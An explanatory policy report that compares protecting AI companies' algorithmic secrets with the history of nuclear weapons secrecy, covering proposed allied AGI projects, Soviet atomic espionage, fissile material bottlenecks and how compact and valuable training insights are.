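# Why algorithmic AI secrets may be harder to protect than nuclear weapons design

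## What is being protected, and why allies enter the question

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build, and an algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner keeps confidential. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold many such secrets. The US government now treats the theft of AI technology as a security problem. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that aims in part to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries, according to Lawfare.

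Writers on AI policy usually compare protecting AI secrets to protecting nuclear weapons designs, which the United States has guarded since the 1940s. Some draw on that history for models of control and others for warnings. The comparison is relevant to whether the United States should include allies if it ever led a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Allied countries have money, chip factories and researchers that such a project could use, but including them would also increase the number of people who know the secrets.

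### What a rival could want

A rival trying to catch up with a leading AI developer could go after its algorithmic insights, model weights or compute. A thief would have to carry away something very different in each case.

Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to build AI models, such as a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, or a recipe for training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. An insight may be in a code repository or an internal memo, but it is also in the heads of the researchers who found it.

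Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model does its tasks well. The file that holds them is, for most purposes, the trained model. Anyone who copies the file and has the chips to run it can use the model without paying for the training. But the file contains little information about how the developer produced it, so a thief who has this year's weights may still be unable to build next year's model.

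Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, together with the chips that supply it. Because chips are physical, a rival has to make, buy or smuggle them, or rent time on someone else's. Insights and compute can partly substitute for each other, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A developer that learns to get the same result from half the computation has in effect doubled its stock of chips.

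A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a workable design and fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A spy can copy the design because it is information, but fissile material is a physical substance made in large industrial plants, so it can't be copied.

So algorithmic insights roughly correspond to the weapon design, and compute to the fissile material. Weights fit the analogy badly because their nearest nuclear equivalent would be a finished bomb that its owner could copy for free, which does not exist. It also helps to distinguish weights from insights because defending one does not automatically defend the other. A company can lock a huge weights file inside a few machines and watch for large transfers, but the researchers who know how to make the next one take that knowledge home every evening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025),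 a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets as separate problems.

The comparison between chips and fissile material has some merit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the chip supply chain is the more concentrated of the two. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its member countries' controls on nuclear exports, lists goods with both civilian and military uses, and each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Frontier training also looked, when Belfield wrote, as if it would be very hard to hide. He projected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a data center with tens of millions of chips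 and a five-gigawatt power supply, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

All of this assumes, as Belfield openly states, that more computing power will continue to drive most of the progress. He concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if significant algorithmic improvements came along. That concession matters more here than the projection, because if an insight sharply cuts the computation a capability requires, whoever steals it needs fewer chips. Restricting chips would then be less like restricting fissile material. How much such insights reduce the need for chips in practice is an empirical question, and much of the comparison depends on the answer.

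### A US-led AGI project remains a proposal

A US-led AGI project would be a national or allied effort to build AGI. No such project exists. There are only scenarios and proposals, which differ on whether other countries would take part.

Barnett and Scher describe the version without partners, a "US National Project" in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They base this scenario on earlier writing by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They think the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous and favor an international halt instead. They do say the project would limit the spread of AI capabilities, though it could do so only if it kept its secrets. They classed the world of May 2025 as "Light-Touch", in which private companies develop AI and the government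 intervenes little.

The US government has become more involved since then, but companies still build the leading models. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that under the June 2026 order, developers of the most advanced models can volunteer to give government agencies and selected private partners access 30 days before release, and that the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews of models, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through them. In these arrangements, the government examines models that companies have already built. The government also has a large AI program of its own, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is scientific research and it has not been assigned to build AGI. According to TRT World, the Department of Energy is using the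 program to join national laboratory supercomputers, AI agents and federal scientific datasets into a single platform.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, has the name that most suggests an AGI project, but the name comes from a change in government terminology. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) quotes Trump describing the Force's task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country in the lead. The Force will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious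 organizations, a list that does not include foreign governments.

Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

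The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that members agreed at the meeting to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The part of the Force's work most relevant to protecting secrets is a reporting system, which Michael is to build, for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Kupor told Curi that it was too early to know what the group would recommend, but that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. The Force could in principle recommend a national project, but for now it is a committee that coordinates policy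 and has no mandate to train a model.

### What an allied project could look like

In a paper dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". Governments and companies would pool their money, build very large computing clusters together and use them for the most demanding training runs on the path to AGI.

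The members would be the United States and allied democracies, among which he names Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He also suggests including AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta), the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia, Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC, and ASML of the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. He would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptably high.

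Belfield argues that the United States would want partners partly to share the cost, which could run to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and partly because allies control resources it would need. American firms design the chips and run the data centers, but much of the manufacturing in between depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Britain and Canada also have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have electricity. The allies have some leverage because they could withhold these resources or put them into a rival project. Belfield doubts that a rival project would get far, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense. He also expects a joint project to look less threatening to adversaries, because a surprise attack is harder to plan in secret when several governments and companies have to agree to it.

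He models the organization on the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and allies help fund. A partner's tier in that program reflects how much it contributes, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. He thinks CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that people often cite as a model for joint AI projects, is a poor guide because particle physics has little military use, while AI has a great deal.

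What the allies would see depends on how the project shares its model, and Belfield leaves two options open. Users in member countries could send requests to a model that stays on the project's own machines (API access). Or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and serve it to local users. He likens this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a licensee can copy the weights and still have the original to show the inspector, whereas a plant no longer has the uranium it ships and can account for every kilogram.

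Neither option in itself gives allies the algorithmic insights. But if British and Canadian researchers are part of what the allies contribute, some of them will work on training the model, which they cannot do without knowing the methods. Governments would also learn when a training run is due, how long it will last, and how much compute and what data it will use. An ally could therefore have a great deal of access to the model and almost none to the insights behind it, or the reverse. The risk to algorithmic secrets varies widely between the possible arrangements for admitting allies.

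The allies would have little say in decisions. Belfield considers unanimity, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, and expects the US government to reject all of them for fear of deadlock or of losing a vote. He thinks it would more likely make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting its allies. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiate before joining and from the threat to leave.

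His plan starts with a pilot and grows with each generation of chips. If it goes well, the remaining private and national efforts merge into it, until perhaps one project does the work of four. Spies would then have fewer organizations to penetrate, but the merged project would hold far more secrets.

Belfield acknowledges that the United States would not want adversaries to steal the AI systems or the "technical insights into building" them, and that it may fear allies make successful espionage more likely. The precedent people have in mind is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb. Fuchs joined the project through an ally, but Belfield also notes that several other atomic spies were Americans. He proposes keeping the clusters on US soil, having US national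 security agencies run their physical, personnel and computer security, and building on the trust that already allows the United States to share sensitive intelligence with its closest allies.

Belfield ranks the alternatives on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. It comes second on security, behind a purely national project but ahead of the private companies that hold the secrets today, so by his ranking, whether involving allies improves security depends on the alternative. These rankings are his own judgments, and they don't show how wide the gaps are.

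### Two answers

The size of those gaps depends on two quantities. The baseline leak probability is the chance that a given insight reaches a rival even if the project admits no allies. The marginal risk is the extra chance of a leak from adding one more participant.

One answer is that every added participant is dangerous, because a single insider could give away a valuable method in one conversation. An insider here is someone with legitimate access who passes on secrets, deliberately or by accident. Each ally brings more insiders, so on this view the United States should involve as few participants as it can.

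The other answer is that security is already so weak that including allies would add little risk. If a capable rival can already get most of what it wants from American companies, excluding allies would do little to protect secrets, and the United States would give up the allies' money, chips and researchers.

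## How nuclear weapons stayed scarce after their designs leaked

The spread of nuclear weapons has depended on what recipients could do with a leaked design, as well as on whether it leaked. In 1945 Soviet spies gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US documents. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, in large part because fissile material is hard to get.

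### What the US government published

The US government itself released a good deal of information about the bomb. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of Princeton's physics department. The report described the laboratories and production sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, as well as the physics of fission and chain reactions, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Smyth explained in the preface that citizens were responsible for national policy and needed to understand the subject, so he wrote for the engineers and scientists who could explain it to them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted to make clear what its many former employees could and could not discuss.

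Princeton University Press published its own edition of the Smyth Report in September 1945. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) calls it an instant bestseller that explained "in painstaking detail" how the bombs were made. But *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) points out that Smyth wrote mostly about physics because the physics was not very secret, and physicists around the world knew much of it before Hiroshima. Smyth left out the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the plants that made the fissile material.

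Officials guarded the output of those plants even more closely. Information about the Manhattan Project's costs and sites eventually came out, but production rates stayed among the most secret nuclear information of the Cold War. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) explains that this was because an adversary could use the rates to estimate how many bombs the United States could build.

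The report was still useful to the Soviet Union, which quickly translated it into Russian. Soviet engineers could learn from it which routes to fissile material had worked and roughly how much effort they had taken.

### What stolen plans did for the Soviet Union

Soviet intelligence had by then obtained much of what Smyth left out. A secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow as early as October 1941, but nobody acted on it. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the document was disinformation (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

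Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, saw the intelligence in late 1942. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he wrote that it provided "very important guidelines for our research". Klaus Fuchs later supplied the description of the plutonium bomb from inside Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of that bomb, though probably not an exact one. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

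The Soviet Union had the design at about the time the Americans first tested it, but it lacked uranium. When Stalin made the bomb his top priority on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, his officials did not know where the uranium would come from. They had not prospected for it, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project. According to Holloway's figures, at least half of them were mining or looking for uranium, while the weapons laboratory and the production plants together employed about 100,000.

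Historians' estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary, and all are judgments about what would have happened without it. The Carnegie Corporation reports Holloway's view as "months or even years". In his book, he wrote that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. The National Security Archive puts the saving at "a year or two". Another historian of the Soviet bomb, Michael Gordin, doubts that it was large, because Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking what the spies sent.

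The pace of the Soviet bomb project also depended on the supply of uranium and plutonium. At the end of the war, a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. Some historians credit the entire espionage effort with saving about as much time. Problems with plutonium production later closed the first production reactor for a year, and highly enriched uranium did not arrive until 1951. Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947, but the test took place in August 1949.

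Producing fissile material does not account for all four years. The war had wrecked much of the Soviet Union, and turning even a good description into a working weapon took engineering. The country did have excellent physicists, so it could use stolen papers that many countries could not have used. But it still had to build a nuclear industry, and Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that this took slightly longer than the whole Manhattan Project.

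### A design from open sources

By the 1960s a capable government may not have needed spies to design a bomb. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two US centers for nuclear weapons design, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, to design one as if they worked for a small country. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for the next state to acquire nuclear weapons.

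The physicists could read only unclassified literature, though they could run calculations on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because they might have learned from an experienced weapons designer's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They had one large advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos because they knew a bomb could work. They could also draw on two decades of open publications about explosives, shock waves and reactors.

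The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of effort. One reason was that the designers chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

Nobody built the device, but the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of it in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies giving classified briefings, without knowing whether their design would have worked, until James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson said the explosion would have been comparable to the one at Hiroshima. The weapon was too big for a missile but small enough for an airplane or a truck.

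The experiment has limits as evidence. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three ranked in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The participants also recorded possible security leaks they had come across at the laboratory, so their isolation was imperfect. Government censors have removed the experiment's main conclusions from the public version, so outsiders depend on what the participants and officials said about it. Even so, it is hard to argue that secrecy about the basic design was still what kept a well-staffed government from getting a bomb.

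In an appendix on the experiment, C. R. Henry concluded that making the plutonium would be the major expense of the weapon. Henry estimated that a plant able to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus another $10 million or so a year to run, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design, by comparison, had taken the equivalent of one physicist working for three years.

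### "Born secret" information and the *Progressive* case

Dobson and Selden worked from public sources, but their design was legally secret from the moment they produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified.

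Information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". The government reads this rule as covering even what a private citizen works out without seeing a classified document. The rule was straightforward to apply to the Livermore physicists, who held security clearances and worked for a government laboratory, but not to a journalist.

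In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, prepared to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from open literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, and in March the federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. American courts rarely block a publication in advance. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large industrial base and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

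The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, a researcher for the defense found similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, in reports that officials had declassified by mistake. Then, in September, another Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had assembled his own account of the weapon. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government can apply the born-secret rule to private citizens, and the rule remains law.

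The case shows that an idea is hard to protect once several people can reconstruct it independently, and that the idea is of little use to a country without fissile material. As Holloway points out, a country needs a fission bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb, so Morland's readers would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Why fissile material is a bottleneck

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A person could lift either amount, so the difficulty is in producing it.

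Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. Plutonium is easier to separate because it differs chemically from uranium, but it barely exists in nature. A country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel in another plant.

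The Manhattan Project's spending shows how much of the effort went into this. The table groups the site-by-site figures through the end of 1945 from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars at the time | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium, and heavy water | 130 | 7% |
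| Los Alamos, weapon design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and government overhead | 107 | 6% |

According to Wellerstein, about 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants that produced fissile material and about 4% to Los Alamos. He notes that almost three-quarters of the budget was spent on physical plant rather than operations. About one American in a thousand worked on the project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone would not have produced a bomb.

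These shares exaggerate what a later country would have to pay. The United States did not know which method would work, so it tried several at once. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Both the American and Soviet wartime programs gave up on centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas. After the war, small teams in both countries made centrifuges work with improvements that Ord describes as relatively minor. The centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, which sharply reduced the cost of the material.

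Making fissile material also leaves traces. The Oak Ridge complex used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States, according to records Wellerstein cites. Production requires ore and unusual chemicals, which intelligence agencies can track. The CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* recounts how American officers began tracing Soviet uranium production after World War II from a report that trucks were carrying boxes of calcium, labeled for a Soviet destination, to Berlin every afternoon.

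But noticing a program is easier than judging its progress. According to a CIA history, American analysts in December 1947 doubted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain that it could not have one before 1951. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Centrifuges have since made programs easier to hide, because a centrifuge plant is smaller than the wartime enrichment plants and uses far less power. The public learned of Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, when an opposition group exposed it.

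### Skills that do not fit in a document

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that material was only part of the explanation, because designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their contrast with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. If weapons depend on skill, a stolen document transfers only part of what a country needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if designers stopped working and trained no successors.

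The early American laboratories offer some evidence that building a bomb took more than a written design. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Dennis adds that when Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two test devices still failed. Training a good physicist as a weapons designer took about ten years, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers.

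The Nth Country Experiment seems to contradict this, since three beginners did well without any such training. They succeeded partly because they only had to complete a design on paper. Dobson and Selden were also attempting something that had worked in 1945, while Livermore's first designers were trying new types of weapon with new materials. A country that wants a crude bomb probably needs much less tacit knowledge than one that wants a warhead to fit on a missile.

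Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it. Britain's experience fits that conclusion and also shows that skilled people were not enough to produce a bomb quickly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had people with firsthand experience as well as documents. But the Atomic Energy Act cut off American cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own production plants. It did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

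### When the method of making material leaked

The clearest breach of the barrier to making fissile material came through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British-Dutch-German consortium that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan thus learned how to make fissile material by the most efficient method then available.

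Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges, buy components abroad, learn to run thousands of centrifuges together and accumulate the uranium. It could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan's return, and it first tested one in May 1998. Dennis cites news reports that China also gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift, if it happened, did little to speed up Pakistan's program because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon.

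Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Libya bought equipment from his network and received weapon design documents, but it never produced highly enriched uranium and gave up its program in 2003. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan was offering. Since Pakistan built a bomb a decade after the same kind of leak, the outcome seems to have depended heavily on a country's engineers and industry.

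Politics also kept the number of nuclear states down. Many governments that could have made fissile material for weapons decided not to, often because they had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or relied on American protection. Japan has no nuclear weapons, though it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium (about 5,000 significant quantities), most of it stored in Britain and France. But a government's promise not to misuse such material is easier to trust because inspectors can weigh it.

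Secrecy about the bomb's design failed against the Soviet Union before the war was over, and by the late 1960s three newcomers could apparently design a bomb without the secrets. Control over fissile material mostly held, although determined states got past it after years of work. The bomb is therefore poor evidence that the United States can keep a decisive technical secret for decades, because it was the shortage of material, rather than secrecy, that kept nuclear weapons scarce. Whether the comparison applies to algorithmic secrets depends on whether a thief would face a similar second barrier, and whether chips could provide it.

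## How compact and how valuable algorithmic insights are

An algorithmic insight can be as short as one equation or as long as the complete software for training a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count new ideas and the code that implements them as insights if they materially improve an AI system. Their definition, based on published literature and the views of 20 experts in AI and security, excludes model weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

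### What an insight consists of

The RAND researchers sort insights by the stage of a model's life they improve:

- Training insights apply before or during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They include new architectures (the arrangement of calculations inside a model), ways to select training text and ways to keep a very large run from failing.
- Post-training insights improve a model after pretraining, usually at low cost. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant.
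- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. Storing its numbers less precisely saves memory, for instance, and prompting it to write out its reasoning can improve its answers.

How easily an insight leaks depends partly on its size, how many employees need it for their work, and the medium that holds it. A thief can get the same training recipe by hacking a computer, taking a document or talking to someone who knows it.

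Some insights can also be observed from outside the company. Anyone could see that OpenAI's "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, did better on hard questions, though a small change to training may leave no visible trace in the product. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that this innovation had come first from OpenAI within the previous six months, and that Anthropic had since made advances of its own.

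How much a thief would want an insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others find it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put shelf life at weeks to years.

### The attention formula

The transformer is the architecture behind most of today's language models. A team at Google published it in 2017 in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, allows a model to use information from other words in a text when it processes each word. The operation fits on one line:

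Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model first turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for all the words, and d is the length of each key. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Multiply a word's query by every word's key, which gives each pair of words a relevance score.
2. Divide the scores by the square root of d.
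3. Apply the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Use those weights to take an average of the values.

Dividing by √d is a small step that helps the model train, and an engineer could remember it after seeing it once. Suppose each key has 64 numbers, so that √d is 8, and two words have scores of 24 and 8. Without the division, softmax would give the first word about nine million times as much weight as the second. Training would then barely adjust the scores, because small changes to them would have almost no effect on the output. With the division, the scores become 3 and 1, and the words get weights of 88% and 12%.

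A working model needs more than the formula. Attention ignores word order, so the Google team had to supply the order separately. They ran several attention operations side by side, placed ordinary neural network layers between them and worked out a schedule for the size of the training adjustments. They trained their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips, using millions of translated sentences. The paper describes all this in about 15 pages. Developers have since added many refinements, including faster code for computing attention and designs that use only part of the network for each word.

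A finding can also be very short even when it took many experiments to reach. In 2020 a team that included Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Amodei published rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Their rules favored larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, describes the change as correcting a single mistake by developers whose settings were otherwise about right. A rival who heard the conclusion before publication could have applied it without repeating the experiments.

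Learning the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data is similar to what the Soviet Union learned from the Smyth Report about which routes to fissile material had worked. But Soviet engineers then had to build the plants, while a developer with enough chips and text can apply the rule to the next training run.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, which experts at their workshop thought could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

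### A page against a terabyte

A page of about 500 words takes up roughly 3 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, roughly 300 million times as much. The middle row of this table assumes 50,000 lines of code of 40 characters each.

| What a thief takes | Approximate size | Equivalent in pages |
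|---|---:|---:|
| Written explanation of one idea | 3 kilobytes | 1 |
| Code for a large training pipeline | 2 megabytes | 670 |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 330 million |

Because the weights are so large, a company can defend them by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to send out the full terabyte, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. At the same rate, the one-page explanation would get out in about a quarter of a second. A limit low enough to stop the page would also stop nearly all other communication.

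Such limits do not fully protect weights. A company that answers a billion requests a day with a page of text each sends out three terabytes daily. To keep weights from leaving in that traffic, it would have to limit each machine separately or check that the outgoing data consists of answers. A thief might also compress the file or walk out with a disk. But each of these methods moves a lot of data, which the company might notice. An employee could explain the one-page idea aloud in three or four minutes without touching the company's network.

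The training pipeline falls in between. At two megabytes, it would pass through the same one-gigabyte limit in about three minutes, so the limit would do little to protect it. But 50,000 lines of code are too many to memorize, so a thief who wants the whole pipeline has to copy files, which can leave a record, or photograph a great many screens.

### Secrets worth $100 million

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said of algorithmic secrets at its event that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He did not give an example or explain how he arrived at the figure. He was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets and thought they might be succeeding. He was also asking the US government for more help defending AI companies against industrial espionage.

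The figure is plausible for a company that spends enough on training. Suppose a developer finds 12 equally useful insights in a year, and together they make training six times as efficient. Each would improve efficiency by about 16% and cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run by almost $140 million. In practice, some insights would be worth far less and a few far more. The value also depends on the developer's spending, so an insight that saves 14% would be worth only $14,000 to a laboratory with a $100,000 training budget.

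But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that other insights are complete training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, and that larger and more complex innovations are inherently harder to steal. So Amodei's remark fits only some secrets. An engineer who leaves without the code for such a pipeline may still remember which few choices made it work, though a rival would have to rewrite the rest.

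The same researchers argue that some insights may be worth more than any single model, because a thief can apply a stolen method to every model it trains later. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A rival that stole this method before publication could have made any language model it trained much more useful.

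That method's history also shows why a description may not be worth much at first. Researchers published an early version in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, and it became far more valuable once companies had large language models to apply it to.

Anthropic's redactions to a report on its research are further evidence that it considers written descriptions valuable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing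 what it had agreed to keep secret. But redacting a report takes a company little effort, so the redactions don't prove that every deleted passage was very valuable.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure the combined value of many insights by how much less compute developers need to reach the same result. An early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), tracked the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 developers needed only a 44th as much compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Better hardware brought an elevenfold gain over the same period.

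Language models improved faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an older estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers also increased training compute about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year.

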